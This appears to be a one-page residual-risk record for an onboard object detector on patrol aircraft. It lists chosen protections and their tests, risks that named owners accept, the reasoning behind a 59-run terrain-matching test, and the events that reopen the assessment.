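Residual risk is the risk that remains after the protections are in place and that someone knowingly accepts. The record of it should fit on one page, because the person who signs it has to read it. The entries below cover A1, A2 and an A3 attacker who holds two aircraft for thirty days without opening any chip. They exclude A4 and any state that controls both the accelerator's maker and the repair depot.

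| Chosen protection | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' programs on their own server; ECC and IOMMU on | List the programs on the detector's GPU and read both settings after every restart | Only the service's programs; both settings on |
| Terrain matching | Add slow drifts to recordings of past patrols | An alarm before the error reaches 100 m, in 59 of 59 runs |
| Attested release with a four-hour lease and separate keys | Submit an old version, an altered detector and a report from a delisted aircraft | The server refuses all three |
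| Four detector versions | Build deceptive patterns from one version and try them on the rest | Success on the rest at least a third lower |
| Onboard detector rerun on the ground | Secretly alter a few weights in one aircraft | The team finds it within a week |
| Repairs by a firm that doesn't make the accelerator | Check ownership and subcontractors every year | No shared owner |
| Random images for the operator | Suppress the boxes on known trucks during a drill | The operator reports every truck in the sample |

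| Accepted risk | Reason | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, at about 12 trucks a year | Ground patrols cost less than jam-resistant antennas | Fleet commander |
| A foundry's hidden circuit or fast-ageing adders | No other factory makes the chip | Head of procurement |
| A state laboratory reads the weights from a wreck | Full protection needs a new onboard computer | Fleet commander |
| A rare triple bit flip on the ground server | Only the service's own programs now run there | Head of ground systems |

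The test uses 59 runs because a terrain-matching system that missed 5% of drifts would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing them all, if the runs are independent. Passing all 59 is therefore reasonable evidence that the true miss rate is below 5%, at least for drifts and terrain like those in the test. Passing five runs would be weak evidence, since the same system would do so 77% of the time.

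Each risk owner must be able to pay for a remedy or stop the flights. An engineer who can do neither can't accept the risk on the service's behalf, even if they understand it best.

The assessment reopens once a year, and sooner after any of these events:

- Researchers publish a new fault attack on the server's card or the aircraft's type of memory, or a new way to forge attestation.
- A supplier changes its owner, foundry, conversion software or repair subcontractor.
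- The service adds a sensor, a language model or a new user of the ground server.
- A protection fails its test, or one aircraft shows errors that the others don't.
- An aircraft goes missing.

The last event requires action the same day, without waiting for a meeting. The key server removes the aircraft from its list, and the service withdraws that aircraft's detector version from the rest of the fleet. The assessor then switches to the ranking for an attacker who has captured an aircraft. The record allows for two wrecks, so if this is the third, the record's tests no longer cover the attacker, and the fleet commander has to sign again or ground the remaining aircraft.
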